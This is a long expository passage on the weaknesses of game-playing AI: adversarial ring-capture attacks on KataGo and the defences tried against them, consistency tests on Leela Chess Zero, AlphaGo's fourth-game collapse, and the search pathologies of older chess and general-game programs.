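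A vision transformer can help test the role of the convolutions, because it relates any two points on the board directly rather than through the points between them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained one entirely by self-play. It reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. An adversary adapted to it won 78% of games by capturing rings, even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Without that adaptation, the original adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Convolutions therefore aren't necessary for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likelier cause, because playing an opponent with identical strength and reasoning does little to make a program explore unusual positions.

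Network design still seems to matter somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players. Each network then played the adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. Both networks were smaller than KataGo's and learned from human games instead of self-play, so the result may not carry over to KataGo. But it fits the explanation that rings are too rare for training to reward learning about them, and that the type of network affects how hard they are to learn.

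### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested three countermeasures to KataGo's weakness: the vision transformer, the extra ring positions in KataGo's official training, and a longer contest between KataGo and a series of adversaries.

Since December 2022, the official training has started some self-play games from positions based on the attack, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, this worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a network from that month at just 32 visits per move. But after the researchers trained the adversary further against networks with this protection, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

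Adversaries also beat later KataGo networks. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training, but the researchers produced another adversary that used larger, longer rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

They also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. Go's superko rule forbids any move that would repeat an earlier board position. In what the researchers call the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, as if it could then capture one back. Superko forbids the recapture, and a dead group of enemy stones comes back to life. The network's input includes which moves superko forbids, so it had the information needed to avoid the mistake on the next move. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but was much less successful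 against deeper searches. Pelrine could reproduce it only against KataGo at a single visit, and several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

The second defence went through nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. During KataGo's training, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, so attacks made up a far larger share of its experience than in the official training. Each new version of KataGo soon beat the previous adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But the final adversary won 42% of its games against the final version of KataGo at 65,536 visits.

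The researchers then trained an adversary that had not taken part in the earlier rounds. It also learned to capture rings, using less than 5% of the computation that went into training the defended program. The table compares its results with those of the other attacks.

| Program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
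| Extra positions, May 2023 | Adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
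| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defended program in these rows still lost a large share of its games to some attack. The rows don't rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the programs used different amounts of search. The fresh adversary's drop from 81% to 4% shows that the nine rounds had some value when KataGo could search more deeply.

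The failures of these defences are better evidence of what KataGo learned than the original attack is. If the network had learned how rings work in general, a ring of a different size or with different stones inside should have caused little trouble. The nine adversaries varied these details in ways that people find minor, and a person who understands one version can defend against the others. KataGo seems to have learned only about the particular kinds of ring in its training, from which each new variety was again almost absent.

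Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computation. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defensive training in their nine rounds. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the program's weaknesses, and that methods for finding attacks with less computation would help. They also propose training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar's league did, but did not test this.

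### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo is still widely used and still being trained, according to its developers' May 2026 release notes. Its software has since gained support for transformer networks, which may make it stronger for the same computation, but the vision transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that this change alone would fix the weakness. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates can't be applied directly to the networks of 2026, which have had more training on rings.

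KataGo's margin over people in ordinary play may also be smaller than its reputation suggests. In 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo, given a two-stone head start, won two of three games against it, apparently without using this kind of attack.

KataGo's estimates also change with further analysis. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) compares a new collection of analysed openings for the small 9-by-9 board with the 2024 version. Most lines that were rated as draws in 2024 are still rated as draws, but the estimates for some less favoured variations changed a lot. Such revisions are normal in deeper analysis, but they show that estimates can be stable for the main lines and unreliable for positions that the program has explored less.

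### Contradictions in a chess program's estimates

An adversary shows how badly a program can do against an opponent that exploits it, but not how often the program misjudges other positions. No person can check each estimate of a superhuman program, so Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero on pairs of positions that must have the same value. If the program gives the two positions very different values, at least one of those values is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

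For instance, if a player in check has only one legal move, the positions before and after that move must have the same value, because the player had no choice. Swapping the colours of all the pieces and turning the board around also changes nothing. If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board by 90 degrees doesn't change the value either, since the other pieces move the same way in every direction.

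Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount when Leela used 400 visits.

| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
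| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but some would decide a game. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to zero because White could force checkmate.

Rotation produced the most failures. The researchers randomly generated positions without pawns for this test, while the other tests used positions from a database of games. Positions without pawns are unusual in real games, so this result fits the idea that estimates are worse for rare types of position. However, the rotation test compared each position with seven altered versions and kept the largest difference, which gave it more chances to find a failure.

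More search reduced the contradictions slowly, with eight times as many visits cutting the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they replaced random sampling with a program that gradually changed positions to make the contradictions larger. Checks like these must still miss some errors, because a program that overrates a position and its mirror image by the same amount gives them matching values. KataGo could misjudge a ring and its reflection in this way.

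### Comparison with perfect play

In simple chess endgames, researchers can check the program against endgame tables, which list the result of every position with up to seven pieces if both sides play perfectly. Haque and colleagues compared Leela's moves with these tables in all non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces, including the kings. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so moves that only delayed a win did not count.

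| Pieces besides the kings | Positions | Mistakes by the network alone | Mistakes with 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

Leela played the three-piece endgames perfectly with 400 visits, and its error rates in the four-piece endgames were tiny. The search usually corrected a poor policy when the value estimate was accurate, but a small search could lead to a worse move when the estimate was wrong. In one position the policy preferred the winning pawn move, but for about the first 2,700 visits the search chose a king move that only drew.

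The network made mistakes more often in unusual positions. Only 3.4% of the queen-against-rook positions in the study were draws, and the network went wrong in 2% of these, compared with 0.15% of the wins. Haque and colleagues also grouped the positions by the number of moves needed to reach checkmate, and the network made mistakes more often in groups with fewer positions. This may suggest that the network is weaker on positions it rarely saw in training, but a position that is rare in the table isn't necessarily rare in self-play, and Haque and colleagues did not count how often each type occurred in training.

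Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, found a similar imbalance in some five-piece endgames. When White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, Leela's network missed 1.1% of the wins but 3.4% of the much rarer draws. With a rook and bishop against a pawn, however, it did slightly better on the rarer draws than on the wins. These figures are for the network without search. A search of 400 visits greatly reduced the mistakes in the four-piece endgames that the researchers retested.

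Go has no complete tables of this kind, but a program can solve certain endgames exactly if safe stones divide the board into small, independent areas. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used such a solver to test KataGo on positions derived from a set of mathematical Go problems. Starting from winning positions in one collection and using 500 visits per move, KataGo beat the solver in 90.8% of games. On the 22 original problems, which were harder, it found a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 visits.

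White wins these problems by only half a point with perfect play, so giving up a single point loses the game, and human players would also find many of them difficult. Saving a ring is easy by comparison, but KataGo's mistakes on both tasks show the same limit of search. As the number of visits rose towards 102,400, the strong network's success rate first improved and then fell. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing move as it searched further, because its estimates for the losing moves stayed high throughout.

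## How a wrong estimate of the position leads to erratic play

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, 4–1. In the game it lost, AlphaGo made a serious mistake while its value estimate was still high. After the estimate fell, it played a series of moves that made its position worse.

### AlphaGo's fourth game

AlphaGo had won three games. In the fourth, it built a large area of influence in the centre while Lee took territory around the edges. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Lee had been trying since the second game to take profit early and then invade at the last minute.

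On move 78, Lee wedged a stone into the middle of AlphaGo's area. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) cites Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that AlphaGo had given this move a very small probability. In a forum post, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude (2016) recalls an interview in which Hassabis put it at less than 1 in 10,000.

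AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was the mistake. Hassabis said that the value network's output "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87" (NPR, 2016). AlphaGo then began to make strange moves that lost points, and it resigned after 180 moves (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*).

The 70% estimate may have been reasonable when Lee played move 78. Michael Redmond, a professional who commentated on the match, told Garlock after reviewing the game that the move didn't work. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review by an online analysis service, reports that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead in the continuation. If they are right, AlphaGo was still ahead until it chose the wrong reply, and its estimate was wrong only for the next eight moves.

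### False confidence

A program that chooses moves by its estimated chance of winning will defend only if defending raises that estimate. Suppose it scores a defensive move at 96% and a move that takes territory elsewhere at 98%. If the opponent can answer the second move by killing a large group, the program's real chance of winning after that move may be only 5%. Unless its search finds that answer, the program will take the territory because that move scores two percentage points higher. KataGo left its cyclic groups undefended for this reason.

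A very low policy probability can keep the search from finding the answer. In the formula given earlier, the search's bonus for an untried reply is c × P × √N, where P is the policy's probability for the reply and N is the number of visits to the position before it. Suppose c is 1, the policy gives the expected reply 50%, and the surprising reply starts with a value 0.05 lower. The search first tries the surprising reply after about 100 visits if the policy gives it a probability of 1%, but only after about 260,000 visits if the probability is 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's settings were different, but its search would also have spent few visits on a reply with such a low probability.

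The low probability AlphaGo gave move 78 explains its lack of preparation better than it explains the bad reply. Once Lee had played the move, AlphaGo could search from the new position regardless of that probability. Uberdude suggests that this search started with less analysis than usual, since a search can reuse work from earlier moves and AlphaGo had done little on this one. But AlphaGo must also have overrated the position after its reply, move 79, or missed Lee's best continuation. Garlock reports that DeepMind's team was still trying to understand the mistake the next day.

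False confidence can be easier to see in a program that chooses moves without searching ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict how Stockfish, the strongest chess program of the time, would score each legal move. Their agent plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. The largest version reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

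In one game, this agent gave up a rook for a knight and rated its own side as better. Stockfish did not, and neither did the chess masters who analysed the game for the researchers. On the next move, the agent's estimate reversed to match Stockfish's. Searching even a few moves ahead might have shown the problem before the capture. The agent still won, so its opponent must have made mistakes too.

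### Despair

AlphaGo's strange moves began at about the time its estimate fell. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf (2016), who develops the Go program SmartGo, criticises moves 87 and 161. Both were threats that Lee could easily refute, and AlphaGo lost points or future opportunities by making them. Kierulf blames the way the search averages its results. *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo*, by Hall, quotes a similar explanation from Mile Gu, an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University. Gu says that when every reasonable move is likely to lose, the program plays moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent finds the one correct reply.

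For example, suppose a program is behind and its best sound move wins 3% of the time. It can also try a trick to which the opponent has 20 possible replies. One reply refutes the trick and wins the game, while any of the others gives the program a 60% chance. If the program treats all 20 as equally likely, the trick scores

19/20 × 60% + 1/20 × 0% = 57%

The program therefore rates the trick 54 percentage points higher. But a strong player will always find the refutation, so the trick's real chance of winning is zero, and playing it loses the 3% chance the program had.

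Monte Carlo tree search is less crude than this, because it gives more visits to the replies that turn out best for the opponent. Suppose it visits each of the 20 replies once and then gives every further visit to the refutation. After 190 visits, the trick's average has fallen to 19 × 60% / 190 = 6%, which is still twice the sound move's score. It takes 380 visits for the average to reach 3%. If more than 5% of the visits keep going to the wrong replies, the average stays above 3% however long the search runs.

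Minimax, an older way of scoring moves, assumes the opponent will choose the best reply the search has found, so it would score the trick at zero as soon as the search found the refutation. Kierulf recommends treating threats this way because whether the opponent answers is a yes-or-no decision, not a matter of statistics.

AlphaGo's estimates must have been higher than those in the example, because DeepMind had set it to resign when its chance of winning fell below 20%. The same error can occur if the sound move scores 25% and the trick 30%. Kierulf's explanation fits the timing and the type of move, but he was working from the game record, not AlphaGo's search data. AlphaGo had also learned from human games which replies to expect, so its policy should have favoured an obvious answer to a threat. Kierulf's explanation therefore requires the search to have still given the other replies enough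 weight to affect the choice of move.

Relying on a mistake can be rational, since a player in a lost position can win only if the opponent goes wrong. Strong human players often complicate the game when they are behind, but they try to set problems that are hard to solve. A threat with an obvious answer is a poor gamble, however many wrong answers it has. The program has a wrong model of which mistakes the opponent is likely to make.

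### Saturation

When a program is far ahead, it may estimate about a 99.9% chance of winning for several different moves. The differences between these estimates can be smaller than their random errors, so the program's choice is close to arbitrary.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, use a formula for the chance of winning at Go that makes this easy to see. Their program, SAI, estimates how many points it will win or lose by, and how certain that margin is. In slightly simplified notation, its win rate is

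ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(m + x)))

where *m* is the expected margin, *x* is a number of imaginary bonus points, and β measures how settled the score is. In an ordinary game, *x* is zero.

Suppose β is 0.5. In an even position, a move that gives away two points lowers the win rate from 50% to 27%. If the program is 14 points ahead, the same two-point loss lowers it from 99.91% to 99.75%. The second drop is about 150 times smaller. Morandin and colleagues compare this to the vanishing gradient, a problem in training neural networks where a curve becomes so flat that its slope gives little information about how to adjust the network.

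In Go, giving away points is mostly harmless as long as the estimate is accurate. As the program's lead shrinks, the curve becomes steeper and points start to matter again. But if the program has missed a danger worth ten points, the points it gave away earlier may decide the game.

### Won games that the agent did not finish

Ruoss and colleagues found that their chess agent sometimes stayed in a winning position indefinitely without making progress. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves. The researchers converted all of these to a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three had the same training label as a mate in twenty.

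The agent also predicts values in 128 equal bins, so the top bin covers everything above about 99.2%. Under the formula that converts Stockfish's scores into percentages, a player reaches this bin with an advantage of about 13 pawns, more than a queen. Narrower bins would separate some of these positions, but not the forced mates, which all have the same label.

In one game, the smallest version of the agent could have forced mate in three moves but played a move that led to mate in five. The slower plan would still have won if the agent had followed it. But the agent has no record of its earlier moves and chooses afresh each turn, so it may switch between winning plans without completing any. Each extra move is also another chance to make a serious mistake. If the agent makes one on 1% of its moves, it has a 39% chance of making at least one in 50 unnecessary moves.

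The researchers' fix applies when the agent's five best moves all score above 99%. They check this with Stockfish and, if it confirms the result, play whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest. This gives the agent a consistent plan, but the plan comes from a program that searches. A chess game can also end in a draw if the same position occurs three times, and the agent has no access to earlier positions. The researchers therefore set a move's score to 50% if it would cause the third occurrence. The agent still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

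The indecision may partly explain why the agent's rating was only 2299 against other programs but 2895 against people. People often resign when they are clearly losing, but programs usually play on, so the agent has to finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that ratings in the two groups may not be comparable, and that the agent's occasional tactical mistakes do it more harm against programs. They didn't test how much each explanation contributes.

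The same study tested play from unfamiliar starting positions. In Fischer random chess, the pieces on each player's back row start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are of little use. The smallest agent was rated 2054 at ordinary chess, mostly against other programs, and 1539 at Fischer random. On a single rating scale, a player rated 1539 would score only about 5% against one rated 2054, but these two ratings may not be comparable because different opponents play each version. The researchers did not report Fischer random results for the larger agents.

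Still, the scale alone is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 500 points. The agent simply plays the move with the highest prediction, so the likely cause is that its predictions are worse in positions that don't arise from the usual start. It learned from ten million human games, with no search or self-play of its own in training, so the weakness doesn't depend on learning from self-play.

### When a careless-looking move is correct

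A move that gives away points can be correct. If only winning counts, a move that wins by half a point in 99 games out of 100 is better than one that wins by 30 points in 90. A human player with a large lead may make the same choice, giving up some territory to avoid a complicated fight.

This justifies a move only if the program is actually at least as likely to win after it and the players don't care about the margin. The margin does matter to someone who wants to use the program to learn good endgame play, or to measure a player's strength by how many points of handicap they can give.

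The first condition is harder to check, because the program's own estimate may be wrong. In the fifth game against Lee, for example, AlphaGo made an exchange on move 58 that let Lee capture a group AlphaGo could apparently have saved. In *Game 5*, DeepMind's commentary, Fan, Gu and Zhou report that AlphaGo's win rate barely changed and that its data did not show the confusion of the fourth game. They call the choice foolish from the perspective of a human looking for the best move, but point out that the captured stones helped AlphaGo make a large profit at the bottom of the board soon afterwards.

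A safe lead can't explain this sacrifice, because AlphaGo's estimated win rate was 56% at move 26 and only passed 70% around move 68, after the profit at the bottom. According to the British Go Association, Redmond estimated the loss at about five points. A loss of that size should have noticeably lowered the win rate in a fairly even game. Either the captured stones were still worth nearly as much to AlphaGo as living ones, or its estimate missed part of the loss. Both explanations fit a steady estimate, and AlphaGo's eventual win doesn't show which is right, because it could have recovered from a real mistake.

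A better check is to have a stronger program analyse both moves, or to play many games from each resulting position. This works only if the second program doesn't misjudge the same kinds of position as the first.

### Changing what the search tries to achieve

Programmers can reduce despair and saturation by making the search pay attention to points as well as wins. The simplest method adjusts komi, the points White receives because Black moves first. The adjustment exists only inside the program. If *m* is the real margin and *b* is a virtual bonus, the search counts a game as won when

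m + b > 0

When the program is behind, it chooses a positive *b* that gives it a good chance of "winning". When it is far ahead, it can choose a negative *b*, so that it must keep playing well to stay ahead. Petr Baudiš studied how to adjust this bonus during a game in the Monte Carlo programs that preceded AlphaGo. Kierulf writes that SmartGo uses this technique, which also leads to more reasonable moves in handicap games.

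In the earlier example, suppose the program is four points behind and adds a bonus of five points to its score. The sound move keeps the deficit at about four points, so it counts as a win in, say, 70% of continuations. If the opponent refutes the trick, the program falls six points behind, which still counts as a defeat. Even if all 19 wrong replies count as certain wins for the program, the trick averages only 19 / 190 = 10% after 190 visits. The program therefore chooses the sound move and stays close enough to benefit if the opponent makes a mistake later.

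The drawback is that the program now treats a four-point loss as acceptable. Unless it reduces the bonus before the game ends, it will never take the risks it needs to win. The method also requires the program's estimate to adjust correctly when the komi changes. Kierulf thought the method would not work well for AlphaGo, because its value network had learned to estimate which side was winning but not by how much.

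SAI was designed to provide such an estimate. Morandin, Amato and colleagues first tested it on a 7-by-7 board in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), and the 2019 study extended it to 9-by-9. During self-play, the program sometimes goes back to an uneven position and starts a new game from there, with the komi changed to make the position even. The network therefore practises close games with many values of komi. On the 7-by-7 board, it did not learn to estimate the margin accurately without these games.

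SAI can then choose moves by its average win rate over a range of bonus points:

ν = 1 / (x_λ − x_μ) × ∫ ρ(u) du, from x_μ to x_λ

Two settings, λ and μ, determine the ends of the range. A setting of 0 means no bonus, and a setting of 1 means the bonus that would make the current position even. For values in between, the program finds the bonus *x* for which

ρ(x_η) = η × 0.5 + (1 − η) × ρ(0)

where η stands for either λ or μ. If λ and μ are equal, it uses the win rate at that one point instead of an average. It fixes the range before comparing the moves, so that it scores all of them on the same scale.

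The table applies this to the program that is 14 points ahead, again with β at 0.5.

| Settings | Score if it keeps its lead | Score if it gives away two points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 (ordinary win rate) | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 0.901 | 0.813 | 0.088 |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.231 |

With both settings at 1, the program always plays as if the game were even and tries to win every point. This worked well against weak opponents. When SAI's strongest networks played White against the weakest opponent in the 2019 study, their average winning margin rose from 7.5 points to about 31, with very little loss in win rate. Against equally strong opponents, the networks' win rate fell quickly as λ increased. Morandin and colleagues had expected this, because a program playing for more points takes more risks, and one that is behind overestimates its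 chances.

They largely avoided the problem by changing the settings only when the program's estimated win rate was above a threshold. With λ at 1, μ at 0.5 and a threshold of 70%, White's average winning margin in games between equal networks rose from 8.9 to about 17 points. White still won at least 60% of its games, compared with 69% before. The threshold limited the drop in win rate but may not have removed it, so larger margins may still mean fewer wins.

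KataGo takes a simpler approach. Morandin and colleagues describe Wu's program as maximising a combination of its win rate and a function of the score, which has the general form

V = P(win) + c × E[f(score)]

where *c* sets how much the score matters, *f* converts points into a value, and E is the average over the results the program expects. Suppose that, after multiplying by *c*, saving two points adds 0.005 to V. This is enough to decide between two moves that both win 99.9% of the time, but not enough to make the program accept a drop in its win rate from 60% to 55%. The function *f* should not be a straight line, or a small chance of an enormous win could outweigh a much better chance of a narrow one.

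None of these methods reveals a danger that the search has missed. If KataGo wrongly counts a doomed group as alive, both its win rate and its predicted score are wrong, so combining them does not help. KataGo already used a score term when it lost to the attacks on cyclic groups. Preventing false confidence requires better estimates or a search that reaches the danger in time.

### Agents with no live estimate

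AlphaStar's odd behaviour in StarCraft II needs a different explanation. Its value estimate could not have caused a sudden change of plan during a game, because Vinyals and colleagues used it only in training. The estimate also needed the opponent's view of the game, which AlphaStar didn't have on the ladder. Including that view made learning much more effective. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with it won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for agents trained without it.

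OpenAI Five doesn't search either, so its forecast of a 2.9% chance of winning could not push it into desperate moves.

A value estimate can still affect how such an agent plays, because it influences what the policy learns. In simplified form, AlphaStar's training changes the probability of an action in proportion to

G − V

where *G* is the result that followed and *V* is the result the estimate predicted. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If the agent wins from an even position, the difference is 1, and training makes the actions it took more likely. If it wins from a position with an estimate of 0.98, the difference is only 0.02, so the effect is 50 times smaller.

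Something like saturation can therefore occur during training. Once an agent nearly always wins from a certain kind of position, tidy play there brings little more reward than untidy play, as long as both win. Vinyals and colleagues also did not discount rewards over time, so a slow win counted as much as a quick one. This could be why AlphaStar sometimes trapped its own units, if it usually won those games anyway. They did penalise the agent for departing too far from a policy that imitated people, which should have discouraged some of this behaviour. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether such lapses were more common in games that AlphaStar was already winning easily.

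## Older programs that search from the rules

For decades, the best chess programs learned nothing from practice. Their programmers supplied the rules, a formula for judging positions and a method of looking ahead. Such a program has no training distribution in the usual sense, so it can't fail in a strange position for lack of practice, but it can still play badly if its formula misjudges the position.

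### Minimax on a small tree

The formula is called an evaluation function. A simple one for chess counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, then subtracts the opponent's total. Serious programs add many other features, such as the safety of the king:

E = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each *f* measures a feature of the position, and each *w* is the weight that the programmer gives it.

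Minimax search applies this formula to positions a few moves ahead and assumes that each side will choose its best move. Suppose the program can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Program's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −4 | +9 | −4 |

The opponent would answer A with the reply that leaves the program one point ahead, and B with the reply that leaves it four points behind, so the program plays A. If it had averaged the scores of the two replies to each move, it would have preferred B, by 2.5 to 2. In a deeper tree, the program works back from the last positions in the same way, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

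Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer while examining fewer positions. Once the program has scored A at +1 and found a reply to B that scores −4, it can skip the other replies to B, because none of them could make B the better move. With 30 legal moves in every position, a search six half-moves ahead evaluates 729 million positions without pruning. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, pruning reduces this to about 54,000.

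### What carries over

The program generates its legal moves from the rules for each position. If it can win a knight by force within its search depth, it will find the winning moves even if the position has never occurred before. In the formula for J, a low *p(s)* gives rare situations little influence on what a policy learns, but a search from the rules doesn't use *p(s)*.

The weights don't adapt in this way. A rook is worth about five pawns because, in most games, lines eventually open for it. Behind a wall of locked pawns it may be worth less than a knight, but the formula still counts it as five pawns unless the programmer has added a term for this. The weights summarise what programmers know about ordinary games, so they play some of the role that a training distribution plays for a network.

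Fischer random chess, also called Chess960 because it has 960 starting arrangements, separates the two parts fairly well. The search works as before, apart from a new castling rule. In 2005, the program Shredder won both of its Chess960 games against the Hungarian grandmaster Zoltán Almási, while Peter Svidler, then the Chess960 world champion, beat another program, The Baron, by 1½ to ½. Two-game matches are too short to measure a drop in strength, but the programs could clearly play Chess960 competently.

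Stockfish's programmers did have to adjust its evaluation for Chess960, where a bishop can start in the corner and its own pawn may shut it in for most of the game. This almost never happens in ordinary chess, and the penalty they wrote for it applied only in Chess960. Without the penalty, the program would have valued a trapped bishop almost as highly as a normal one until its search found some concrete harm.

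Rating lists for Chess960 can't show how much strength engines lose from shuffled starts, because they compare engines only with each other and would miss a loss shared by all of them. A better test would compare an engine's moves with those of a much deeper search, from both normal and shuffled starts.

### Programs for games they have never seen

General game playing takes the idea much further. In a competition that began in 2005, programs get the rules of a game only when the match is about to start. The games have included checkers on a cylindrical board and tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. In *The International General Game Playing Competition*, Genesereth and Björnsson (2013) explain that the rules are logical statements that define the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move and the final score. The rules of tic-tac-toe take fewer than 50 lines, and those of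 chess take several hundred. The organisers also disguise the names of pieces and actions, so a program can't use stored knowledge about a piece such as the bishop.

The early entrants used minimax with features that make sense in many games, such as the number of legal moves each side has. Cluneplayer, the 2005 winner, played practice games before each match to set the weights for these features. In the final game of the 2006 competition, it put a heavy weight on restricting its opponent's choices. The game was a form of checkers in which captures are compulsory, so the most effective way to restrict the opponent was to offer it pieces. Cluneplayer did so, usually without being able to recapture. It had the exact rules and followed them correctly, but its weights favored moves that gave away pieces.

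CadiaPlayer avoided this problem by having no evaluation function, and so no weights that could be wrong for the game. *CADIAPLAYER* (Björnsson and Finnsson, 2009) describes how the program plays thousands of simulated games to the end, scores them by the rules and averages the results. It uses Monte Carlo tree search for the first moves of each simulated game and mostly random moves for the rest. CadiaPlayer won the competition in 2007, 2008 and 2012. In the 2007 preliminaries, which used more than 40 types of game, it took over 85% of the available points in the harder second half, while its closest rivals all took well under 70%.

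Random play can also mislead a program, however. In the board game Breakthrough, each side tries to get one piece to the far edge. Björnsson and Finnsson show a position in which CadiaPlayer at first favored advancing a piece to a square where the opponent could take it. Every reply except the capture loses for the opponent, so a random opponent usually goes wrong and the move looks excellent. CadiaPlayer has no neural network, but this is the same error as AlphaGo's refutable threats.

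Their remedy was to record how well each move had done on average, whatever the position, and to choose moves in the imaginary games with probability

P(a) = e^(Q(a) / τ) / Σ e^(Q(b) / τ)

where *Q* is the move's average score out of 100 and the sum runs over the legal moves. With τ set to 10, a move that averages 80 is about 7.4 times as likely as one that averages 60. The capture in Breakthrough is good in many similar positions, so the imaginary opponent starts to find it. The improved program beat the old one in 89% of Breakthrough games, though it gained nothing in Connect-4 or Quarto, where few moves are good in general.

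These programs need exact rules and a simulator fast enough to play many games within the time limit. When Björnsson and Finnsson gave one copy of CadiaPlayer twice as much time as another, the copy with more time won between 63% and 78% of matches, depending on which of four games they played. The method struggled with some chess-like games because random players can shuffle pieces for hundreds of moves without finishing. Björnsson and Finnsson call it "helpless" on complex puzzles with few solutions, where random play almost never finds one.

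The competition's organisers have also held exhibition matches between the winning program and a person. According to Genesereth and Björnsson, the person won the first and the program won all the later ones up to 2012. One exhibition a year isn't much evidence of strength. But unlike the trained agents in the earlier sections, the programs could practise the game only during the time allotted for the match.

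### The horizon effect

A chess program can't search to the end of the game as CadiaPlayer's simulations do, so it has to stop earlier and apply its formula to the position it has reached. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), the computer scientist Hans Berliner called the resulting errors the horizon effect.

Most programs already had a partial safeguard called quiescence search. When the main search reaches its limit, the program continues with captures only, until no captures are worth making. Otherwise the search might stop just after the program takes a rook with its queen, before reaching the move where the opponent takes the queen.

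*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an example in which a black pawn attacks White's bishop. If the bishop retreats, another black pawn advances and traps it, so White will lose the bishop whatever happens. A program that looks three half-moves ahead goes wrong in this position.

1. It considers the retreat, sees the pawn advance, and finds in the quiescence search that it will lose the bishop.
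2. It then tries giving away a central pawn. Black takes the pawn and White retreats the bishop, which uses up all three half-moves.
3. The quiescence search finds no capture that wins the bishop, because the trapping move is a pawn advance and not a capture. The formula therefore counts the bishop as safe at the cost of one pawn.
4. The program gives away the pawn. On the next turn the threat is still there, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to postpone it again.

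On the usual scale, the program has now given up three points trying to save a three-point bishop that it will still lose. Berliner reports seeing programs continue this way for five or six moves and turn a good position into a hopeless one.

He also describes an opposite error, in which a program takes a small gain now because a larger one lies beyond the horizon. In one endgame, White can push a pawn at once and win a knight for it. Two preparatory bishop moves would let the pawn become a queen safely, but that line is longer than the three half-moves the program searches, so it chooses to win the knight.

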